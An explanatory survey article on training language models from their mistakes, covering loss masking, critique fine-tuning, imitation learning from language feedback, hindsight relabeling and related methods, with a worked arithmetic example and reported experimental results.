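# Training language models on critiques, error corrections and described mistakes

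## What does it mean to train a language model on its mistakes?

A language model is a program that continues text. Training one on mistakes means adjusting it on text that pairs a wrong output with a comment on it: a label, a critique, an explanation of the error or a corrected version. The wrong output may come from the model being trained or from another model, and the comment may come from a person, a stronger model or a tool such as a compiler. These comments are plentiful, since users complain about chatbot answers and failed software tests produce error messages. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written feedback between the two usual training signals, because it carries more information than a bare score and costs less than a full demonstration.

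Language models learn largely by imitation, so a model trained on text that contains errors may learn to make the same errors.

*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called LeMa. One of its prompts uses a word problem to show OpenAI's model GPT-4 how to correct a faulty solution. James makes a film for $2,000. Each DVD costs $6 to make, and he sells it for 2.5 times that. He sells 500 a day, five days a week. How much profit does he make in 20 weeks? The faulty solution correctly calculates that James sells 50,000 DVDs (Step 1), that each sells for $15 (Step 2) and that each brings in $9 of profit (Step 3). Step 4 multiplies $9 by 50,000 to get $450,000, but omits the $2,000 that the film cost. The right answer is $448,000.

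### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Training minimizes the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of that product. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the loss. This makes the text in the batch more probable and, because the probabilities at each position sum to one, makes the alternatives less probable as a group.

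In the film problem, the two versions of Step 4 are identical through "$9 * 50000". The wrong version continues with an equals sign, while the right one continues with a minus sign and the $2,000. Training on the right version moves probability from the equals sign to the minus sign there.

Pretraining applies this loss to enormous amounts of general text. Supervised fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round on chosen examples, usually a prompt and a response. The loss function stays the same, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains, but developers change the data and add a mask. Loss masking leaves chosen tokens in the text that the model reads without training the model to produce them. *Aegis* (2025), a work on tracing faults in systems of several AI agents, writes the masked loss compactly:

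$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the rest of the text, and θ the weights. The mask *M* is 1 for a token that counts toward the loss and 0 for one that does not. The model still conditions on masked tokens when it predicts later ones.

Developers normally mask the prompt so that the model learns to answer questions, not to write them. In conversations with several turns, some developers count only the model's last reply toward the loss, while others count all of its replies, according to the RLHF Book. If the first reply is the $450,000 solution and the second is the repaired one, counting every reply trains the model to write both. Masking also matters when comparing datasets, because if each dataset has a different mask, the effect of the data can't be separated from the effect of the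 mask. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematical training in Bangla, therefore used the same mask for both of the datasets it compared.

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights or train a small add-on to them, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the model uses *W* + γ*BA* in place of *W*, where γ is a constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-64 add-on for it contains roughly 524,000. An and colleagues used rank 64 by default, with a variant called QLoRA that uses less memory. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learns less efficiently once the data exceed the add-on's capacity. So when a model trained with LoRA fails to learn from error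 data, the cause may be the add-on's limited capacity rather than the data.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning uses no target text. The model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A common method samples several attempts at one problem and subtracts their average score from each score. Suppose the model tries the film problem eight times and reaches the right answer, $448,000, twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. In the simplest version, that −0.25 applies to every token of a wrong attempt, including the three correct steps. If all eight attempts leave out the cost of the film, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

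A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. Thinking Machines calculates that a typical run of 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yields at most 320,000 bits, whereas supervised learning gets some signal from every token. The score also doesn't show where the error is. Written feedback such as "Step 4 leaves out the $2,000" does, which is much of its appeal. However, reinforcement learning can directly make an attempt less likely, while the ordinary supervised loss can make the $450,000 solution less likely only by making something else more likely.

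The two approaches also differ in where the training text comes from. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data come from another source, such as a stronger model or a textbook. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but a novice rarely reaches the positions in which the grandmaster plays them. A model that has seen only clean solutions has a similar problem once it writes $450,000 in Step 4, because no solution in its training continued from that error. Its later steps can then move further and further from the kind of text it was trained on.

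Error data can also be off-policy, meaning that the mistakes come from models other than the one being trained. Much of the work described as a model learning from its own mistakes uses such data. An and colleagues, for example, collected wrong solutions from several models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, and fine-tuned models of different sizes on the pooled data.

### One error, five training examples

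Training can use the wrong solution to the film problem in several ways. The middle column of the table shows text that the model reads but that is masked from the loss, and the right-hand column shows the text that counts toward the loss.

| Format | What the model reads | What training makes it produce |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answer alone | The problem | The full right solution, ending in $448,000 |
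| Error and label | The problem and the $450,000 solution | "No", a verdict that the solution is wrong |
| Error, explanation and correction | The problem, the $450,000 solution and a request to find and fix the error | "Step 4"; the reason (it ignores the $2,000 cost); a new Step 4 and the answer $448,000 |
| Error as context, critique as target | The problem and the $450,000 solution | An assessment: Steps 1 to 3 hold, Step 4 omits the cost of the film, the answer is wrong |
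| Critique as context, refinement as target | The problem, the $450,000 solution and the critique | A whole new solution, ending in $448,000 |

Training on the corrected answer alone is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the baseline for everything else. The error-and-label row follows *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025), which computes the loss on both the answer and its "Yes" tag when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, it stays in the context and only its "No" tag counts toward the loss. The order matters a great deal, because putting the label first and making the answer the target is a form of hindsight relabeling, in which the model does learn to write the $450,000 solution, though under a label that marks it as bad.

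An and colleagues use mistake-correction pairs, which consist of an error, an explanation and a correction. Their training targets restart at the faulty step and omit the correct steps before it, because they think a model learns little from copying those steps.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, used the critique as the only training target. Training maximizes the probability of a critique *c* given a question *x* and an answer *y* of uncertain quality. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged about 56% of the answers in the main dataset correct, so the model learned to write approvals as well as objections. In practice, this format overlaps with the mistake-correction pair, since a critique may also suggest the fix.

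In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the refinement format's training signal as a triple of input, critique and revised output, and ask whether the critique should stay in the training text. If a developer removes both the critique and the wrong attempt, only the film problem and a right solution remain, which is the corrected answer alone. The feedback helped produce that solution, but the model is not trained on the feedback itself.

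### Why should showing an error help?

Supervised training makes its target text more probable, and the loss doesn't distinguish errors from correct text, so an error becomes more probable too unless it is masked. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, raise this worry about retry data, in which a single solution contains a wrong step, a signal of error and then the right step. For the film problem, such a solution would read, "The profit is $450,000. No, that leaves out the cost of the film. The profit is $448,000." The error is part of the target, so a model could learn it as readily as the correct answer.

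Masking the error removes that danger and brings up another difficulty. With the wrong step and the signal of error masked, Ye and colleagues ask, does retry data not simply reduce to clean data? And if the aim is a solution with no errors in it, why not train on exactly that? (In their own experiments on synthetic arithmetic problems the mask turned out to be unnecessary.)

A similar question arises for formats that keep the whole wrong solution in the context. Critique training raises the probability of a good critique given both the film problem and the $450,000 solution. A user who asks the film problem supplies no wrong solution, so the model needs a high probability of a right solution given the problem alone. The same weights produce both probabilities, so improving one may improve the other, but the loss does not guarantee this.

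There is a reasonable argument that it should. The corrected solution shows a minus sign and a 2,000 and leaves the model to infer the rule behind them. The explanation comes much closer to stating the rule that profit is what remains after all the costs, including those James pays once. A model that learns to produce that explanation in the right place may come to track one-off costs when it solves problems itself, or it may equally well learn only to imitate the style of someone marking homework. I can see nothing in the formula that settles which will happen, so we need experiments to find out.

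### Fewer errors, better detection, better repair

Experiments can find that error data "helped" in three senses. The model may make fewer errors on its first attempt, writing $448,000 straight away. It may get better at detecting errors, recognizing that the $450,000 solution is wrong when it reads it. Or it may get better at repairing them, turning that solution into the right one with or without a critique. The meaning of every result in this field depends on which of these gains the experiment measured.

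*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) measured generation, critique and correction separately on about 3,800 question-and-answer items. It scored generation and correction by counting right answers. For critique it used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged, because a model that flagged everything would catch every error. The three abilities generally rose together across models, but there were exceptions. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, solved 45% of the problems, against 42% for a LLaMA-2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, but scored only 26 on critique, against 48 for the LLaMA-2 model. Correction was harder still for the models of that time. With worked examples in the prompt, only four of fifteen models increased the number of right answers in the set.

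A model can detect that a solution is wrong without locating the error, so *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures detection, localization and correction separately. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of errors and a Claude model only 10%. Yet both corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a DeepSeek model that was stronger overall. A model can evidently correct a fair share of its errors even if it scores low on detection.

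Training can also improve first and later attempts by different amounts. An and colleagues trained models on corrections but did not have them write corrections at test time, so their scores measure first-attempt accuracy. Wang and colleagues likewise trained models on critiques and tested them mainly on solving mathematics problems. Song and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning over two turns, with feedback in between, improved the second attempt but did little for the first. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with three billion parameters did worse on the first attempt after multi-turn training than after single-turn training, and had no clear advantage across eight turns.

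Repair scores should be compared with scores from retrying without feedback, because a second try helps on its own. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared models that wrote themselves feedback with models that revised their answers without it. Depending on the task, the feedback changed accuracy after ten attempts by between −1.2 and +8.7 points. Suppose the film solver reaches $448,000 on its second try. The critique helped only if solvers reach that answer less often without one.

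## How can written human feedback be turned into training data?

Someone who reads the $450,000 solution to the film problem can write "You forgot what the film cost" in a few seconds, but that comment is awkward to train on. A model that learned to produce it would not be answering the question, and ordinary reinforcement learning can't use it unless it is first converted into a score. Early work on dialogue dealt with this by training models to predict the comment. Later work used the comment to obtain a better answer and trained on that answer.

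### Predicting the teacher's reply

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) used short stories followed by questions. In one example, Mary goes to the hallway and then to the kitchen, and the question is where she is. A simulated teacher replied to each answer, for example with "No, the answer is kitchen". In a method called forward prediction, Weston trained a small network to predict this reply from the story, the question and the answer given. For testing, Weston removed the layers that predicted the reply and used the rest of the network to answer questions.

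In the hardest version, only 1% of the answers in the training dialogues were right. A network that imitated those answers reached 19% accuracy, while forward prediction reached 99%, although nothing in the data marked "yes" as better than "no". Weston's explanation is that a network can't predict whether the teacher will approve of an answer unless it can work out the right one. The content of the reply mattered too. With right answers equally rare, forward prediction reached only 30% when the teacher just said "right" or "wrong".

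*Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) found that the method could also collapse when the learner updated itself during the conversation. If one kind of reply dominated, the model ended up predicting the same thing whatever the input. The paper dealt with this by grouping similar replies and training equally on each group.

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, used feedback from people instead of simulated teachers. Their chatbot estimated from each message how satisfied the user was. When the estimate was low, it apologized and asked what it should have said instead. It then learned to predict the user's reply from the conversation before its mistake, with the mistake itself left out of the training text. In a sample of 200 replies, 53% could have served unchanged as the chatbot's next line. The rest were suggestions ("you could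 have said..."), instructions or lists of options. Adding 60,000 raw user replies improved the chatbot regardless of how much ordinary training data it had.

The chatbot chose its replies from a fixed list taken from conversations between people, so it could not produce the phrase "you could have said" itself, but a model that writes its own replies could.

### From a comment to a training example

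Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) avoids that problem by training on an improved answer in place of the comment. A group based mainly at New York University proposed the basic procedure in 2022. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, then tested it on summaries of posts from the website Reddit, in five steps:

1. A model writes a summary of a post.
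2. A person reads both and writes a comment on the summary's most important fault.
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five refinements.
4. A model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether each refinement incorporates the comment. The probability of "Yes", averaged over five wordings of the question, is the refinement's score.
5. Fine-tuning uses the post as input and the refinement with the highest score as the target.

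The fine-tuned model can then write new summaries for people to comment on, and the cycle starts again.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 all used text-davinci-001, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI did not let outsiders fine-tune that model, so Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, instead. The method is meant to repair a model's own mistakes, but in this experiment the mistakes came from a closely related model.

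### Why only the best refinement?

Scheurer and colleagues derive the procedure from an ideal that nobody can reach directly. Let *x* be the post, *y* a summary and *R* a measure of the summary's quality. The ideal model would write each summary with a probability that rises with its quality:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\beta R(x, y))$$

The constant β sets how strongly the ideal distribution $p^*$ favors the best summaries. Minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $p^*$ and the trained model $p_\theta$ is equivalent to ordinary supervised training on summaries drawn from $p^*$.

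Nobody can draw summaries from $p^*$, however. A standard remedy is importance sampling, which draws from some other distribution *q* and gives each sample a weight to correct for the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This works best when *q* is already close to the ideal, $p^*$, so Scheurer and colleagues build human feedback into *q*. They define it as the whole process in which a model writes a summary, a person comments on it and a model refines it. The refinements should be better than first attempts, and therefore closer to $p^*$.

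The weights still contain *q*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the chain produces a particular refinement. Computing it would mean summing over every possible first summary and every possible comment. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that it is the same for all the refinements, on the grounds that good human feedback makes them all about equally good. The weight then depends only on the score. Suppose two refinements score 0.8 and 0.6. With β = 1, they get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. With β = 50, the better one gets more than 0.9999. As β goes to infinity, only the best refinement *y*\* is left, and the loss becomes

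$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the journal version of the work, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the feedback "simply allows us easier access to these refinements". It helps find good training text and has no other role in the objective.

Both simplifications have drawbacks. A model is much more likely to write some refinements than others, and the true weights would correct for that. Scheurer and colleagues see learning a varied range of good outputs as one of ILF's advantages over reinforcement learning, but with an infinite β, each post in practice has a single target.

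### Results on summaries

The method fails if the model in step 3 can't act on a comment. Scheurer and colleagues tested this ability by giving models sentences with up to ten offensive words and asking them to remove up to three specified words and change nothing else. The largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the three smaller ones between 1.2% and 8.2%. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better, scoring 35.8%.

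More recent tests of this ability are harder. *RefineBench* (2025) grades a model's answers against a checklist, then has the model revise them with no feedback, with all the failed items listed, or with only some of them listed, so that the model has to find the rest.

For the main experiment, 31 annotators wrote comments on 5,000 summaries. They also wrote an ideal summary of each post and said which of two other summaries they preferred. Human evaluators then compared the models' summaries of 698 new posts with human-written ones. The table shows how often they preferred the model's summary in each of two rounds of evaluation. The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points.

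| Model | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on the unimproved summaries | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| text-davinci-001, best of 64 | – | 45.1% |
| ILF, best of 64 | – | 50.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that ILF outperforms training on human summaries. Its lead is 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, so the safer conclusion is that the two methods performed about equally well. With only 100 comments, ILF produced a model that did worse than text-davinci-001 had done before any further training. The 2022 experiment had found the opposite, but the researchers wrote those comments themselves and often spelled out what the new summary should include.

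The "best of 64" rows use a reward model, which is trained on the annotators' preferences to predict whether a summary is good. The summarizer writes 64 summaries and the reward model picks one. This raised ILF from 36.0% to 50.8%, level with the human summaries, but it also raised text-davinci-001 to 45.1% without any written feedback. Preferences were also faster to collect. Annotators took about 62 seconds to compare two summaries, 183 to write a comment and 196 to write a summary. Commenting therefore took almost as long as writing the summary itself, which was at most 48 tokens. It would presumably save more time on long outputs.

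### How much did the feedback contribute?

Scheurer and colleagues also had evaluators compare the refinements with the original summaries. A preference rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Refinements written without feedback were preferred 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those written with feedback and 69.1% when the best of five was also selected. So about half of the improvement came from asking the model for a better summary. Feedback added 4.5 points and selection another 5.2, though selection also depended on the feedback, since refinements were scored on how well they incorporated it.

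The comments did steer the rewriting, since refinements fixed the main fault 49.6% of the time when the model saw the comment and 30.8% when it did not. Some of the fixes made without the comment may have been luck, because about 77% of the comments concerned missing information, which a longer summary might happen to include. The evaluators tended to prefer longer summaries. The longest of the five refinements beat a randomly chosen one 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the refinement with the highest score.

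These figures are for the training data, not the trained model. The comparison of trained models did not include a GPT-3 trained on refinements written without feedback, which would have shown how much the feedback itself helped. The closest comparison is with a GPT-3 trained on unimproved summaries, which ILF beat by four points. Those four points are the combined effect of rewriting, feedback and selection, so the feedback's own share was probably small.

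### Feedback on programs

The answer is clearer for code, because unit tests can check each refinement and a model's failures are easy to identify. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) used CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter code model, and 974 Python exercises for beginners. The model made 30 attempts at each exercise and never solved 321 of them. For an unsolved exercise, annotators chose one of the model's failed programs, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and repaired it with as few edits as possible.

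One exercise asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers. The annotator pointed out that it should ignore zero and negative numbers, and the refinement added one line to filter them out.

To test whether the model was using the comments, Chen and colleagues shuffled them. CodeGen-Mono repaired 13.8% of the programs within ten tries when given the right comment, but only 4.0% when given a comment about another program. They then trained a separate copy of the model to make repairs, using 44 examples of a wrong program, a comment and a human repair. Its success rate on a single try rose from 2% to 19%. Since a modest amount of training gave this model much of the ability to use feedback, the failure of smaller models at removing words shows only that they could not use feedback when prompted.

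The trained refiner produced at least one working program for 78 of the 128 exercises set aside for this step. Those 78 programs, each paired with its exercise, were the final model's entire training set. The table compares the final model's results on 100 test exercises with those of models trained on other programs. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results come from the 2024 version.

| Programs used for training | Correct on the first try |
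|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| Human repairs of the model's programs | 33% |
| Repairs by the trained refiner, from human comments | 36% |
| Repairs by GPT-3.5, from human comments | 34% |
| Repairs by GPT-4, from human comments | 32% |
| Repairs by InstructGPT, from its own comments | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |

Thirty unaided attempts had produced no working program for any of these exercises, but written comments led to one for 61% of them, which gave the model correct solutions to learn from.

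The last row suggests that the quality of the comments matters too. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, sometimes praised broken code or commented on something irrelevant, and its comments addressed 1.1 bugs on average, compared with 1.8 for the annotators' comments. But InstructGPT also wrote the repairs in that row, so the low scores can't be attributed to its comments alone. However, the more bugs a comment addressed, the less often the trained refiner repaired the program.

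### Why did refinements teach as much as better human texts?

Evaluators preferred the human summaries to the originals 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the refinements, but GPT-3 learned at least as much from the refinements. This is probably because the refinements were closer to what the model would have written itself. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3's average loss was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries. Similarly, CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probability to more of the benchmark's solutions than of the repaired programs.

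The most informative comparison is between the benchmark's solutions and the human repairs, because people wrote both and both were correct and covered the same exercises. But the repairs kept most of the model's own program, and training on them gave 33%, compared with 22% for the benchmark's solutions. How far the text departs from the model's own attempt therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote it. GPT-4's slightly lower score as a refiner fits this pattern, although 100 exercises are too few to rank 32%, 34% and 36% confidently.

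It is less clear why closeness should help. Chen and colleagues suggest that the weights need less adjustment when the training text is already close to the model's own. But Scheurer and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3 on refinements moved it further from the original model than fine-tuning on human summaries did, with KL divergences of 1.10 and 0.55 respectively. They measured this on text generated without a prompt, not on summaries, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it counts against the idea that refinements work by changing the model less.

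### What the training text leaves out

ILF fine-tunes the model only on the corrected answer, without the original error or the human comment on it. The model is therefore not trained to write the faulty program, and it needs no feedback when used.

The drawback is that the annotator's remark about zero and negative numbers remains only as one line of code, and nothing marks that line as the important one. The final model also isn't trained to find or repair errors. In the code experiment, only the separate refiner gets any such training.

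Scheurer and colleagues tried keeping the comment in the training text. They trained GPT-3 to read a post and a first summary, then write the comment followed by the refinement. Evaluators preferred this model's summaries to human ones only 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for ordinary ILF. The researchers suspect that writing both was too difficult for the model, or that the dataset or training settings were at fault. The tasks at test time also differed, because the ordinary ILF model wrote summaries from scratch while this one criticized and revised summaries by text-davinci-001. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether comments are useful in training text generally.

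### What came after

ILF's main practical weakness was its dependence on people. *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, a post by ILF's developers, explains that a reward model learns human preferences and can then keep scoring new outputs, whereas ILF needs a new comment for every output it refines. The gains from repeating the cycle were also uncertain. After three rounds of 100 comments each, the model was no better than one trained on 300 refinements from the first round (a win rate of 50.9%). Training afresh on the refinements from all three rounds did better, with a win rate of 55.6%, perhaps because training in stages had made the model forget some of what it learned earlier.

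Letting models write the comments removes the bottleneck, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI did this in 2022. By 2026 the practice had spread to other parts of the training data. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) applies feedback and refinement to the instructions in a preference dataset, which records which of several answers is better, rather than to the answers. The paper used 16,000 examples from a GPT model to train LLaMA-3-8B to write both the feedback and the refinements. Training on the refined instructions produced better models on nearly all of the paper's benchmarks.

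Tayal and colleagues contrast early methods such as ILF, which left the critique out of training, with later ones that keep it as context, such as the method in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024).

Reinforcement learning can also include a refinement step. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model receives several of its own answers, each with a score and a critique, and combines their strengths in a new answer. The prompt forbids phrases such as "Improved Response:", so the new answer, like an ILF refinement, doesn't mention the feedback used to produce it.

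*FBOS-RL* (2026) argues that most methods of this kind use feedback either to help the model while it answers or to produce text for it to imitate, and ignore the shift between the prompt with the comment and the prompt without it. The model sees the comment when it writes the refinement, but training treats the refinement as an answer to the question alone, which biases the updates. ILF makes the same simplification when it assumes that *q* is constant. Self-distillation from feedback uses this difference by training the model without the comment to match the probabilities it assigns when it can see the comment.

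## What if the feedback stays in the training text?

Hindsight relabeling keeps the comment and the first attempt, which ILF discards once they have led to a better answer. It places a description next to the output it describes and trains the model to produce that output when given the description. To get good outputs later, the user puts a favorable description in the prompt. Failed attempts can therefore serve as training text without anyone correcting them.

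### A failure at one goal is a success at another

The idea comes from reinforcement learning for robots. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary algorithm learns only that the shot failed, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method therefore stores each attempt with the goal the robot was pursuing and again with a goal it reached, and computes a reward for each. Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses, but not what those actions do.

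Relabeling goals helps most when success is rare. In one test, a program had to turn a string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time, with no sign of progress until the two matched exactly. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so a program that explores at random will practically never succeed. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 bits, and with relabeled goals it solved the task with up to 50.

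Relabeling text could mean rewriting the question to fit the answer. In the film problem, $450,000 is the wrong answer for James's profit, but it is what he makes on the DVDs before paying for the film. Changing the question to ask for that amount would turn the failed solution into a correct example. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with robots that follow spoken or written commands. When a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts some tape in it instead, the attempt becomes a successful example of "put the tape in the bowl".

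Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, apply the same idea to instructions with several requirements. If a response meets four of six requirements, they delete the other two from the instruction and reward the response as a success. The response still counts as a failure under the full instruction, so the model also gets a signal about which requirements it missed.

### A label in place of a new goal

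Early work on language models used a cruder description, labeling the output only as good or bad. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, called their version Hindsight Instruction Relabeling. The model first answers questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A script checks each answer and, if it is wrong, changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". A wrong answer, such as the $450,000 solution, then correctly follows its new instruction. The model is trained on all the answers with supervised learning, and the cycle repeats.

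A model could defeat this scheme by ignoring the instruction. To discourage that, the method adds a contrastive loss, which compares the probability of each output *o* under its own question *q* and instruction *p* with its probability under the others in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{P(o_i \mid q_i, p_i)}{\sum_{k} P(o_i \mid q_k, p_k)}$$

On 12 reasoning tasks, a FLAN-T5 model trained this way averaged about 68% accuracy, compared with 56% for a model trained only on its right answers. Both methods used the same code and settings, so the wrong answers probably account for much of the difference. The wrong answers helped most where right answers were scarce. On a task about tracking five people as they swap balls, training on right answers alone left accuracy unchanged at 15.6%, while relabeling raised it to 61.2%.

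Ten of the 12 tasks were multiple choice, though, and a wrong choice among five options rules out a fifth of the possibilities, much more than a wrong answer to an open question does. The method could also fail without label smoothing, a setting that keeps a model from becoming too certain of its target text. On one logic task, it scored 91.7% with label smoothing but only 23.3% without it, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

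### Putting the bad and good outputs side by side

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts two answers to a question in one training text. The question comes first, then "Bad:" and the weaker answer, then "Good:" and the better one. The model therefore has the weaker answer in context to improve on as it learns to write the better one. When the trained model is used, the prompt contains the cue "Good" and no bad answer.

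The loss excludes the feedback words, because training the model to write them would interfere with its answers. The paper is less clear about whether the bad answer counts. Its formula includes every token of both outputs, but its description of training averages the loss over the last output only. Some templates put the worse output last ("A good summary: ..., a worse summary: ..."), so on either reading the model gets some practice at writing worse outputs after a label that marks them as worse.

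Showing the model both outputs could also let it reduce its loss by copying the first one, since the two are often nearly identical. Liu and colleagues therefore hid a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens from the model during training. Unlike loss masking, this prevents the model from reading those tokens.

The main experiments used models of about six billion parameters, such as GPT-J, and 75 human evaluators. On summaries, the evaluators preferred Chain of Hindsight to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimizes a model against a reward model, by 45.3% to 30.8% (the rest were ties). It also beat fine-tuning with a single quality label before each output, by 42.3% to 29.6%, which suggests that seeing the two outputs together helped more than the label alone. It beat unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of bad outputs, by 61.7% to 21.4%. With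 smaller models, however, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

These results are weak evidence about critiques, because Liu and colleagues didn't use any written ones. They filled in fixed templates from the ratings, so the feedback carried no more information than which output people had preferred. The wording of the templates also made little difference. When evaluators compared the full method with a version that used only binary labels, 74.3% of the comparisons were ties, and the full method won 15.1% and lost 10.6%.

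### Does it help to put the feedback in words?

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* tested this more directly with a method called ALT. ALT places the feedback *f* before the prompt *x* and trains the model to produce the output *y* that received that feedback. The training minimizes −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *f*). In later rounds, the model writes new outputs with the desired feedback in its prompt, a scorer labels them, and training continues.

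An earlier method, Quark, works in much the same way but marks five levels of reward with new tokens that have no prior meaning. ALT replaced these tokens with phrases ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". When GPT-2 continued each prompt 25 times, the most toxic continuation scored 0.148 on average with Quark and 0.082 with ALT. ALT probably did better because a pretrained model already has some grasp of what "nontoxic" means. The paper also reports 62% less toxicity than PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but the PPO score came from an older version of the toxicity scorer. Switching to the newer version was enough to lower Quark's score from 0.196 to 0.148.

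Short labels also worked for summaries. GPT-4 judged ALT's summaries as good as a PPO model's, with a win rate of 50%, although ALT used about a sixth as many training prompts and sampled 96 summaries for each. But when GPT-3.5 wrote free comments instead of choosing a label, the trained model was no better than the one it started from. This may be because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary.

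Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, got free comments to work with a newer commentator, GPT-5-nano. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy, "policy" being the usual term in reinforcement learning for a model that chooses actions. Training has two stages:

1. **Offline.** Qwen2.5-7B writes eight answers to each problem. From each problem with both right and wrong answers, the researchers keep one of each, and GPT-5-nano comments on them. The model then trains on triples of problem, comment and answer, with the comment placed before the problem and only the answer as the target.
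2. **Online.** The model writes new answers with a favorable comment in the prompt. GPT-5-nano comments on what it actually wrote, and the model trains on the answer under this new comment. If a prompt promised "correct and clear" and the answer was wrong, the answer goes into training under the criticism it earned.

ALT and the feedback-conditional policy train a model to write the same output that the comment describes, so the critique-and-revision triple of Tayal and colleagues doesn't fit either method.

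The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 27.0% |
| Right answers only | 30.4% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline | 28.8% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline and online | 38.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from scores (GRPO) | 38.4% |

In offline training, keeping the wrong answers and their comments worked slightly less well than discarding the wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from the online rounds, after which the method matched reinforcement learning. The loss works "without scalar rewards", as the title says, but the researchers used correctness to choose the offline answers and numerical scores to select the favorable comments.

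Accuracy fell to 9.1% when Luo and colleagues used the same brief comments for critique fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the comments instead of giving them to it as input.

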